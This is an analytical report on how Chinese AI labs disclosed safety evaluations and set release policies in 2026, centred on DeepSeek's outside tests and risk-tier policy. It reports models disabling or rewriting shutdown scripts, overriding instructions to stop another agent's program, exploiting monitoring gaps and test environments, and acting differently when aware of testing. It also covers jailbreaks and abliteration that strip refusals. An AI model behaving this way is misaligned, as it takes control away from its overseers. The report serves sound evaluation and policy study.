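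DeepSeek didn't routinely publish such results. Its short description of V3.1, from August 2025, listed scores for reasoning, coding and web search, but none for safety. DeepSeek also published a general explanation of how its models work and how it trains them, partly to reduce the risks of "improper use". V4 followed in April 2026, judging by the date in one version's name, V4 Pro 0424. The *AI Safety Index*, which used evidence up to 3 June, still gave DeepSeek an F for risk assessment.

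Individuals at the company were more outspoken about AI in general. In November 2025, Chen Deli, a senior researcher, warned of AI's "dangerous" effects on society, speaking mainly about jobs. Thorbecke (2025) paid attention because, she wrote in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, DeepSeek seldom issues recommendations or sends executives to summits. Around the same time, researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba wrote that leading AI firms should accept independent verification and be more open, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also carries news. They also warned that exempting open-source AI from China's rules could create risks. In 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put his name to a paper that called the behaviour of AI agents untrustworthy.

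Customers could learn nothing about a particular DeepSeek model from any of this. Two Beijing organisations provided that information in the autumn of 2026, one without DeepSeek's help and the other paid by DeepSeek.

### Fangcun AI's test of V4.1 Flash

Fangcun AI describes itself as an independent safety organisation, and its core members come from Tsinghua University. In October it ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek had released on the 17th, to test whether an agent built on the model would exceed its user's instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. This account comes from a Reuters story on AsiaOne, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

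DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, free computing or special access. Fangcun ran its tests through DeepSeek's public service between 4 and 25 October. Testing began thirteen days before the model came out, so the earliest runs were presumably on the older V4 models that Fangcun used for comparison.

When warned of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, so the behaviour looks more like continuing an unfinished task than self-preservation. Customers can add this instruction for free, but only those who have read the result will know they need it. A 2% failure rate is also still high for a shutdown mechanism, especially in a model that processed about 33.6 trillion tokens on one developer platform in the week after its release.

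Explicit instructions didn't always work either. In one long task the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, although the testers had told it not to interfere with that program. Fangcun also found that the model could exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. The model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including some on blackmail and on access to dangerous tools.

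The model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so Fangcun cautioned that the results might not reflect normal use. The 39% figure could be too low if the model behaved better because it was being observed, or too high if it treated the test as a puzzle to solve.

### Concordia AI's test of V4 Pro

DeepSeek commissioned the other test. Concordia AI designed it, ran it and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings. The two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. Those are good terms, but DeepSeek still chose its evaluator. When the results came out in late November, the model had also been in use for about three months, judging by the 13 August date in its name.

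Concordia compared the model with its April predecessor and one model each from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI. It tested V4 Pro with and without guardrails, the filters a provider runs on its own servers around a model.

| Area | What Concordia found |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Can help users find and exploit flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks, and may make laboratory troubleshooting and the reading of DNA and protein sequences easier |
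| Chemistry | Knows a lot, but trails the strongest models tested |
| Manipulation | Easier to catch than its predecessor, and much more reluctant to persuade people on harmful topics, though still clearly less so than the other models |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself or to act covertly for long; rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them |

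In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best open-weight and the best closed models. But when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology, and made the model at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. However, DeepSeek's guardrails run only on its own servers, so they don't protect copies of the published weights that others run.

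The press picked up the shutdown figures, which are among the least certain. Concordia saw frequent signs that the model knew it was being tested, particularly on the shutdown benchmark, and urged caution in interpreting those results. The gap between 40% and 12% is probably more reliable than either number, provided the model noticed the test about as often in both conditions. Concordia also saw some tendency for the model to look up answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem.

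Fangcun's 39% and Concordia's 40% are close by coincidence, since they used different tests on different models. Fangcun tested DeepSeek's public service, presumably with its guardrails running, and still got more than three times Concordia's guarded rate of 12%. So it would be unwise to treat 12% as the rate DeepSeek's ordinary customers can expect.

Both groups accessed the model online, as most customers do. But people who download the weights can also retrain them to remove refusals, so the unguarded results may understate what a determined person could get from V4 Pro.

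### The policy of 3 December

About a week after Concordia's results, DeepSeek posted a 12-page document on the transparency page of its website. The document is titled a summary, so the company may have a fuller, unpublished version. DeepSeek explained that models' abilities had jumped and that research increasingly suggested frontier models could cause "systemic" harm, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026). The most detailed account is a Chinese technology news article, 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026).

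The policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation here means using persuasion or deception to sway large populations or important decision-makers. DeepSeek leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, which most Western frameworks group with chemical and biological ones.

In each area, DeepSeek promises to assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company distinguishes a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to from one that does deceive them. DeepSeek then compares the model's abilities with those of other leading models and assigns it to one of three tiers in each area, so a model could be in the lowest tier for chemistry and the highest for hacking.

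| Tier | Ability in that area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | No release unless a red-line analysis finds a documented safety margin; committee approval as well |

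The red-line analysis follows version 2.0 of the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia. Assessors must also record how severe and how likely the harm is, how uncertain they are, and how much the model adds to existing dangers.

DeepSeek will approve downloadable weights and its hosted service separately, so a model approved for the chatbot may not qualify for download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). For every model it plans to release openly, DeepSeek will run tests without its own guardrails, since downloaders won't have them. Concordia's results showed how important this distinction is. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

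The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. Members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also promises to keep the staff who evaluate models organisationally independent of those who manage releases.

One of DeepSeek's plainer commitments, a model card for every general-purpose model, could do the most to narrow the disclosure gap. DeepSeek says the card, much like a system card, will confirm the evaluation, name the risks covered, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and give the reasons for release. SemiAnalysis found results at or before launch for only nine of 857 Chinese releases. Outsiders will be able to check whether DeepSeek keeps this promise when it releases its next general-purpose model.

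The company opens the document by restating its commitment to open weights, which it says help research, let outsiders inspect models and allow users to keep their data at home. Some developers nevertheless took the policy as a sign that DeepSeek would stop giving its models away. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which worked from copies other people had saved, reports that on 4 December the file was no longer on DeepSeek's website, but gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy, or may only be correcting or moving the file. On 6 December ChinaTechNews and 郑 described the policy without mentioning the removal. It is hard to hold DeepSeek to the text until the company restores the file or explains why it was removed.

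### What the policy leaves open

The tiers depend on what competitors have already released. If another company publishes weights with stronger hacking capabilities, DeepSeek's L1 ceiling for cyberattacks rises at once, without anyone deciding that the new level is safe. DeepSeek's reasonable defence is that a weaker model adds little danger when a stronger one is free to download. It also promises to consider cumulative risk along with each model's own contribution. But if every open-weight developer used this rule, the ceiling could only go up.

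V4 Pro shows how little the tiers might have changed in practice. Concordia found it weaker than the best open-weight models in all five areas, which would apparently put it in L1 for each. DeepSeek could then have released the weights without a red-line analysis or a committee vote, even though the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the unguarded cases, because the tier depends on a model's abilities and not its tendencies. DeepSeek would still have had to test those tendencies and could have held the model back because of them, but no rule would have required the committee to decide whether to do so.

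The standard for L3 is also loose. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment, sets no fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. Outsiders may therefore not be able to tell whether a margin is generous or very thin. Western frameworks have the same weakness to some degree, and Anthropic and OpenAI have rewritten theirs when a commitment became inconvenient. But their system cards give outsiders more information they can use to challenge the companies' safety claims.

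All the regular committee members work for DeepSeek. Liang keeps control of the company, and the published accounts of the policy don't explain what would happen if he disagreed with the committee. The policy applies to releases of weights and hosted services, so it doesn't clearly cover a model that DeepSeek uses only internally. That gap will become more important if AI does more of DeepSeek's research. 程 and 观察者网 both end with the question of how the company will apply these rules, and 刘 doubts that any lab's voluntary promises will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

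### Why DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek's stated reason, the jump in capability, explains less than it seems to. R1 was close to the best American reasoning models, yet DeepSeek released it without safety results. V4 Pro got a full outside assessment even though it trailed the best open-weight models in every area Concordia tested. If companies started publishing safety results as they caught up with the frontier, DeepSeek should have done so in early 2025, and some other Chinese lab should have gone first in 2026. A modified version of the explanation fits better. Models now carry out long tasks by themselves, so even one behind the frontier can interfere with its own shutdown, and developers can observe the danger directly. Liang's remark about untrustworthy agents fits this version but is only slight evidence for it.

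Foreign criticism came too early to explain the timing of DeepSeek's risk policy. Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea restricted DeepSeek's app soon after R1's release, and NASA and the US Navy told staff not to use it, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. Those governments worried mainly about users' data. Criticism of the models themselves followed in September 2025, when CAISI, the American government's testing centre, reported that an updated R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The policy came more than a year later. Nature's referees, whose approval DeepSeek needed to publish, got safety results from the company much sooner. DeepSeek seems to respond to outsiders who can withhold something it wants.

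Investors can do that too. Sarah Sun, who runs an AI governance nonprofit in Singapore, told Digitimes that American companies publish risk assessments partly to support fundraising, while Chinese companies stay quiet to avoid damaging market confidence. DeepSeek began raising billions of dollars in autumn 2026. On 19 November, 第一财经, which also published 刘's article, asked in a headline whether a round of about 100 billion yuan (roughly $15 billion) had closed, and counted 31 investors. The Concordia report and the policy both appeared within two weeks of that headline.

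The timing fits the fundraising explanation well, but nobody has reported that an investor asked for either document, and Z.ai did not publish a framework in the five months after its stock-market listing. The money could also have let DeepSeek hire testers, but even a poorly funded lab could have afforded to produce both documents.

The example of other organisations explains the content of DeepSeek's policy better than its timing. On 18 November OpenAI described its own controls, which had included a halt to internal training. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed speed limits on AI that improves itself, and his company had postponed a training run from November to January. Chinese reporters compared DeepSeek's policy with these announcements and with promises by Alibaba and Tencent to limit their models' hacking abilities. But DeepSeek could hardly have written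 twelve pages and set up a committee in the three days after Amodei's proposal. The influence of earlier work by Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory is easier to trace, because DeepSeek's red lines come directly from them. Such frontier-safety work had long stayed outside the companies, and DeepSeek adopted it about sixteen months after the Shanghai framework first appeared.

Regulation is the best-supported explanation, provided it includes rules that DeepSeek expects and rules made abroad. China's filing standard still doesn't require anything like the three tiers. The ethics committee does look like compliance, because China's 2023 rules on ethics review in science and technology set the same minimum of seven members and also call for a chair and deputies. Those rules also require some members from outside the organisation, which DeepSeek makes optional. The choice of risks shows European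 influence. The four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI match DeepSeek's four, except that the code also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. The EU was due to start enforcing its rules on such models in August 2026, and the European AI Office chose Concordia as one of twenty organisations for a workshop on outside evaluators that year. EU law can't be the whole explanation, since Mistral, a French company, had no framework in June.

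DeepSeek also has a business to protect at home. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had still not decided in August 2026 how to balance openness against control. Observers had been predicting a crackdown on open weights since R1. In his July speech in Shanghai, Xi Jinping encouraged open source, then called for stronger risk awareness and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster reads the two passages as equally serious. A company that gives away its best models would lose more than most from a ban, so it makes sense for it to show undecided regulators a policy that begins by defending open weights and then explains when it would withhold them. Other Chinese developers that publish their weights have the same reason to write one.

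## Late-2026 releases by Tencent, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba

Four other Chinese developers changed how they released their best models in the second half of 2026. Tencent and Moonshot excluded hacking material from their training data, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) gave selected partners early access, and Alibaba did not release its model's weights. Tencent also published an 81-page system card. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), it was the first from a major Chinese AI company to include independent tests for frontier risks.

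These releases help to test the argument that Chinese labs kept quiet about catastrophic risk because their models were too weak to pose it.

| Release | Tests reported | What the company held back | What it made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai GLM-5.3, August | Hacking benchmarks; a security review before the weights came out | General access at first; weights released in stages | Benchmark scores, then weights |
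| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro, 23 October | A hacking test | Cyberattack material in the training data | The score before and after the cut; weights on 4 November |
| Tencent Hy4, 4 November | Frontier risks, partly by outsiders | Training data on offensive hacking | System card; weights promised with it |
| Alibaba Qwen4-Max, mid-November | None reported | The weights | New guardrails |

### Tencent Hy4

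Tencent changed course within about ten weeks. On 28 August it released a preview of Hy4, a model with 770 billion parameters (Dotson, 2026, *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model*). Tencent's model card, *Hy4 preview*, has sections on benchmarks, known limitations, deployment and fine-tuning, but none on safety.

On 15 September a Tencent vice-president, Zhu Dianjun, told a forum in Jinan that the stronger a model is, the heavier the duty of *anquan*. The measures he described, as reported by 赵 (2026) in *腾讯朱殿君：模型能力越强，安全责任越重*, were mostly ordinary computer security. Tencent isolates its training data, processes customers' data on protected hardware, screens prompts and answers, and limits and logs what agents may do. These measures help prevent theft and abuse of the service, but none of them would show whether the model could help somebody make a weapon.

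By 4 November, when Hy4 went on sale, Tencent was talking about dangerous capabilities. According to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026), the company had filtered out training data on writing exploits, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished code) and penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), but kept what it called "defensive" content.

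A company that plans to publish its model's weights has a good reason to keep dangerous material out of the training data. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but, as Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026) explains, people who download the model can cheaply remove the refusals with a technique called abliteration. If the model never learned the subject, they have to collect the missing material and pay to train the model on it.

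How much protection this gives is uncertain. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a study by Britain's AI Security Institute of models that work with proteins, concludes that filtering removed the targeted ability without much damage to other abilities, but that someone determined to restore it might be able to do so with further training. The method is probably weaker for hacking than for biology. Much of what Tencent removed is on the public internet, and Hy4 can search the web, so it may be able to read some of that material when a user asks.

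Tencent had promised to publish Hy4's system card together with the weights, but on 15 November Techkoll still listed the date for both as unknown. Customers had therefore been using the model for at least eleven days before they could read the results. If Tencent kept its promise, people who downloaded the weights had the card from the start. Whether Hy4 would join the few Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis credited with results at launch depends on whether the launch is dated from customer access or from the release of the weights.

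Tencent says Hy4's biological abilities are well below high-risk thresholds, according to BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026). But the company's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI, thinks AI will soon cross a critical threshold in biology, which could speed up drug discovery but also raise the risk of bioweapons and new pandemics. He points out that attack and defence are harder to separate in biology than in cybersecurity. Tencent's method for Hy4, removing the offensive material and keeping the defensive, may therefore not work for biological risks.

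### Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot had taken a similar step two weeks earlier with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company said that removing cyberattack material from training had cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, the technology news site The Next Web reported in October. The previous model had scored 33%.

Filtering cancelled about a sixth of the gain from one model to the next. The score rose by 48 points, and it would have risen by 57.5 without filtering. If the score is the share of tasks the model completed, filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, which would slow an attacker down but not stop one who can try again.

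The remaining 81% suggests that much hacking ability comes from general programming skill, which no company selling a coding model will remove. Moonshot's weights went public on 4 November, so anyone can try to restore the lost 9.5 points.

Moonshot did publish the unflattering half of the comparison, though. A company that wanted only good publicity could have announced the filtering without the 81% and 33% figures.

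### Z.ai GLM-5.3

Z.ai made nearly the opposite choice. It trained GLM-5.3 to be better at finding security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, then restricted who could use it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes a tiered programme that at first opened the model only to selected security partners. Among the models Z.ai tested, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the CyberGym benchmark and trailed only those two on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks. According to Thorbecke, Z.ai carried out security reviews before releasing the weights in stages.

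This looks like a considerable change from the earlier GLM-5.2. The nonprofit SaferAI tested that model, whose weights were already public, and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biological tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks.

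Z.ai's staged release resembles what American companies were doing with closed models. Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to a select group of cyber defenders, without the usual guardrails (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but restrict its full hacking capabilities to a group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). A head start lets defenders find and fix flaws before attackers can use the same model to look for them.

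However, Google and OpenAI can keep their restrictions for as long as they like, or bring them back if something goes wrong. Z.ai's restrictions end when it releases the last weights, which nobody can reverse. The benefit of staging therefore depends on how much time defenders get and whether Z.ai would cancel the next stage after a bad finding. Thorbecke doesn't report either.

### Alibaba Qwen4-Max

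Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November, claiming that it rivalled the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Thorbecke describes new guardrails for the flagship and notes that Alibaba kept the more powerful version closed. Outsiders cannot remove the guardrails from a closed model.

Safety may not have been the main reason for keeping models closed. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk observed in July that Chinese developers had already begun to close their models to make money. Alibaba can sell access through its cloud business, and it had kept some models closed before the autumn's alarm over hacking.

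Closing a model also ends the independent testing that open weights allow. Outsiders can test Qwen4-Max only as Alibaba serves it, with the guardrails on. The model probably poses less risk than an open one of the same strength, but the disclosure gap will widen unless Alibaba publishes its own test results.

### Comparison with GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, which makes it a convenient comparison for Hy4. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested the model before release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers got access on 26 October, reported their first findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered a final report on 13 November, four days before the launch.

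OpenAI gave the outside testers several versions of the model, including one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio found that an early version with the outer filters switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening (presumably the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders). SecureBio reported this, and before release OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so customers were probably never at risk.

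| Point of comparison | Tencent Hy4 | OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Says biological abilities are well below high-risk thresholds | Rates the model "Critical" for hacking, according to Britain's AI Security Institute |
| Who tested | Tencent and independent evaluators | OpenAI, SecureBio and Britain's AI Security Institute, among others |
| When results came out | At least 11 days after the model went on sale | SecureBio's final report reached OpenAI 4 days before launch; its public summary followed 15 days after |
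| Response to danger | Filtered the training data | Limited access to the strongest hacking abilities; strengthened refusals after outside tests |

So Tencent's delay in publishing was not unusual. SecureBio posted its summary on 2 December, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's general account of the model's safety, appeared about two weeks after the first defenders got the model. It matters more whether outside testers reached the company in time to change anything. They did at OpenAI, but at DeepSeek, Concordia's results came about three months after the V4 Pro version it tested. Thorbecke doesn't name Tencent's evaluators or say when they worked.

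Loss of control is harder to compare. Tencent's launch announcement lists its safety measures under cybersecurity and biosafety. Reuters describes the limits on hacking as a way to prevent loss of control, which is generous, because filtering mainly makes it harder for people to misuse the model. Filtering may also help a little with loss of control, since an agent that is bad at hacking is less likely to break out of a test environment, as an OpenAI agent did in July.

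Tencent advertises that its AI can improve AI, an ability that Western safety frameworks commonly treat as a warning sign. Tencent wrote in August that the Hy4 preview had taken part in its own development and established "an early-stage recursive self-improvement loop". The preview proposed changes to its training, ran the experiments and built on the results. It also raised the throughput of its own inference system by 31.8%. The November version, working with a research agent called Hyra 2.0, sped up the training of smaller models of the same design by 20.1%, according to 智东西's *腾讯Hy4开眼了* (2026).

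These efficiency gains are a long way from a model designing its successor. But the company can clearly measure automated AI research, and it presents the results as a selling point in its announcements. Z.ai did the same with its hacking scores. Thorbecke reports Zilan Qian's remark that many in the West don't realise how far along China is in self-improvement, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

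Tencent told Reuters that it was committed to "a more responsible approach to model training, open-sourcing, and release", but that statement doesn't identify a result that would lead it to withhold the weights. DeepSeek's December policy does, at least for models near the frontier. American practice is less strict than the word "threshold" suggests, since OpenAI released its highest-rated model for hacking to the public with some abilities restricted.

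### Whether safety arrived with capability

If Eric Xu of Huawei is right that Chinese developers are not yet advanced enough to feel the risks, the companies will probably start publishing safety work and restricting their models as those models become dangerous, starting with the most advanced company.

The dates don't fit the broad version of this argument. Hy4's card came about 44 months after OpenAI's GPT-4 system card of March 2023, and DeepSeek's policy came about 39 months after Anthropic's framework of September 2023. Estimates put the capability lag at up to about nine months when the Chinese documents appeared. The lag was longer in 2023, but even a constant two-year lag would have produced a Chinese system card in March 2025 and a framework in September 2025. DeepSeek had already released R1 by then. Something other than capability has to account for most of the delay.

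Frameworks are also supposed to be written before models become dangerous. Anthropic wrote its policy when its models could do little harm, so that it would know what to do once they could do more. A lab that is six months behind has six months' warning. In June 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie predicted that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos, then the most feared model for hacking, before the end of the year. Z.ai still had no framework that month, although a company that expects to reach dangerous capabilities soon has good reason to write down what it will do.

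The explanation works better when limited to particular safeguards. Moonshot filtered its data for a model that would otherwise have gone from 33% to 90.5% on a hacking test. Z.ai restricted access when GLM-5.3 beat two American flagships at finding flaws. Tencent produced its card for the first model that it ranked among the strongest open ones. Each company added protection at about the time its model became more worrying, and did so in hacking, where the danger had become most obvious.

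Two facts still count against this explanation. First, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the frontier, yet Z.ai published its weights with almost no resistance to misuse. Second, the labs with the strongest models have not published the most about safety. *Hy4发布，我们让它写了份腾讯研报* (李, 2026) reports that Hy4 came 14th overall on Agent Arena, a ranking of how well models complete real tasks. It was second among Chinese models, less than 1% behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yet Tencent published the 81-page document, and DeepSeek, which also trailed the strongest open-weight models, published the most detailed policy. Moonshot, which has the stronger model, is known mainly for one pair of scores.

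Tencent says that Hy4 is well behind the best closed models, especially on Tencent's own hardest tests of mathematics, long programming projects and improving other models. So a developer can admit to a lag and still publish safety results. The lag may even make publishing easier, because "well below high-risk thresholds" is a favorable result to announce.

Yao Shunyu reaches the opposite conclusion to Xu's. He thinks the gap between Chinese and American models is small and that the whole industry should therefore be careful. Xu and Yao may be focusing on different things, since Huawei mainly supplies chips and equipment and gains when Chinese labs build faster, whereas Yao has to decide what goes into a model that anyone can download.

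### Incidents, customers and Beijing

The five companies on Thorbecke's list, including DeepSeek, all acted within about four months, although their models differed in strength. This suggests a shared cause, most likely a series of publicised AI hacking cases involving both American and Chinese companies. The South China Morning Post, as summarised by Techkoll, connects the new limits to these cases, and Reuters makes a similar connection. This explanation is close to Xu's idea of feeling the risks, except that a company can learn from another's accident without first catching up.

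ByteDance and MiniMax could be counterexamples. Neither is on Thorbecke's list, nor are Baidu and StepFun. However, the list comes from a newspaper column and may not be complete, and MiniMax released its M4 model in December, after the column appeared. ByteDance has a new safety department, but if incidents alone were enough to prompt publication, such a rich company should have been among the first to issue a system card.

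Foreign customers are a weaker explanation. Chinese models are competing seriously abroad, and *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that America's bet on its most advanced models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Some business buyers are nervous, and a system card might reassure them. ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?* reports that experts remain cautious about the risks.

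But some customers want fewer restrictions. According to Yao, when Hugging Face was investigating the attack on its systems, American closed models, including Claude, refused to analyse the attacker's commands, so the company used GLM-5.2 to read the logs instead. Security professionals also do reverse engineering and penetration testing, so Tencent's filter makes Hy4 less useful to them. Yao proposes a mixture of open and closed models, which he argues would let more people use the technology for defence.

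American sanctions explain even less. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025, but the company did not write a safety framework in response. The threat of sanctions might have more effect, because a company that is not yet on a list has more to lose. But Washington has mostly complained about military ties, data and chips, and removing hacking manuals from a training set wouldn't address any of those complaints.

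Government regulation is a stronger candidate explanation. Reuters reported on 7 July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models, and might bar some future models from public release or keep them for domestic use. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, wrote the next day that policy analysts thought regulation could change soon because models such as GLM-5.2 were closing in on the frontier. On this account, capability still matters, but more because it alarms regulators than because it alarms the labs.

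No public ban followed. Later that month Moonshot released Kimi K3 without any visible scrutiny, and ChinaTalk's staff saw no sign that the government checked new models for hacking or biological abilities. But they thought developers, who constantly talk informally with regulators, would probably seek quiet approval before releasing anything alarming. Asked what Beijing would do with a Chinese model as strong as Mythos, Schneider put the chance of a staged release, starting with ministries and trusted companies, at 65%. His colleague Irene Zhang thought the state would most likely keep the model to itself (45%). A few weeks later, Z.ai's tiers for GLM-5.3 looked like a mild version of Schneider's forecast, though as far as has been reported, the company chose its own partners.

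In the autumn, companies also had new reasons to expect regulation. Framework 3.0 came out in September, and officials later announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI, according to Thorbecke. If the labs acted out of fear of a ban on open weights, those that release their weights should have done more to justify themselves than Alibaba, which has not released the weights of Qwen4-Max. By early December, Tencent had its card, DeepSeek had its policy and outside assessment, and Moonshot had published test scores, while Alibaba had announced guardrails.

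## Kimi K3 and what the gap means for global risk

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights soon afterwards, three months before it cut hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training. Outsiders tested K3's hacking ability and safeguards within a week of the announcement, so the model is a good case for asking how much Chinese labs' limited safety work adds to global risk.

### What K3 can do

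K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a description for developers. Moonshot announced it with scores on 35 benchmarks. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, and all three American models were less than two months old. But none of the 35 benchmarks covered hacking, biology, chemistry or anything else relevant to safety, as an AI commentator, scaling01 (2026), points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

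Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran the hacking tests and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and measures how close it gets to a working attack. In the other test, the model attacks a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. The American average on ExploitBench comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

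| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench flaws that gave the model full control of the target | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | Not stated | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 was clearly weaker than the American models, but its one complete attack shows that it can sometimes compromise a small, poorly defended network on its own once someone gives it initial access. Even a tool that works one time in ten could be useful to a criminal, who can keep trying. However, the simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had a planted route through it, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

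K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The table can't show whether American safeguards are better, because the agencies switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The assessment covered only hacking, so it doesn't show how K3 handles questions about pathogens or reacts to a shutdown.

K3's size limits who can misuse a private copy. ChinaTalk's staff note that a model with over a trillion parameters won't run on a hobbyist's desktop, but that terrorists, criminal syndicates and hostile companies could find enough chips to run it.

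### How far behind

Estimates of K3's lag in July run from about one month to about six, mostly because they measure different abilities.

The shortest estimates come from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to agentic work and short programming tasks. scaling01 placed K3 between the American models that scored just above and just below it and got a gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months. Trend lines through the scores of successive models gave 2.9 months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another index from the same firm and found that the first publicly available closed model to match K3's score came out 95 days before K3's weights.

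The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks and accounts for how hard each one is. By scaling01's preliminary calculation, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on this index, or 6.1 months behind based on the trend lines. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro are about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model at hacking, was six to seven months behind the frontier.

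| Who measured | Models | What the index covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Mostly agent work and coding | 1.2–1.6 (trend 2.9) |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 | General, at release of the weights | 3.1 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General, at release of the weights | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models of 2026 | General, adjusted for difficulty | 4 on average |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | General, adjusted for difficulty | 4.4–5.3 (trend 6.1) |
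| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |

The lag also depends on the measurement date, because it grows each day until the next open release. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December.

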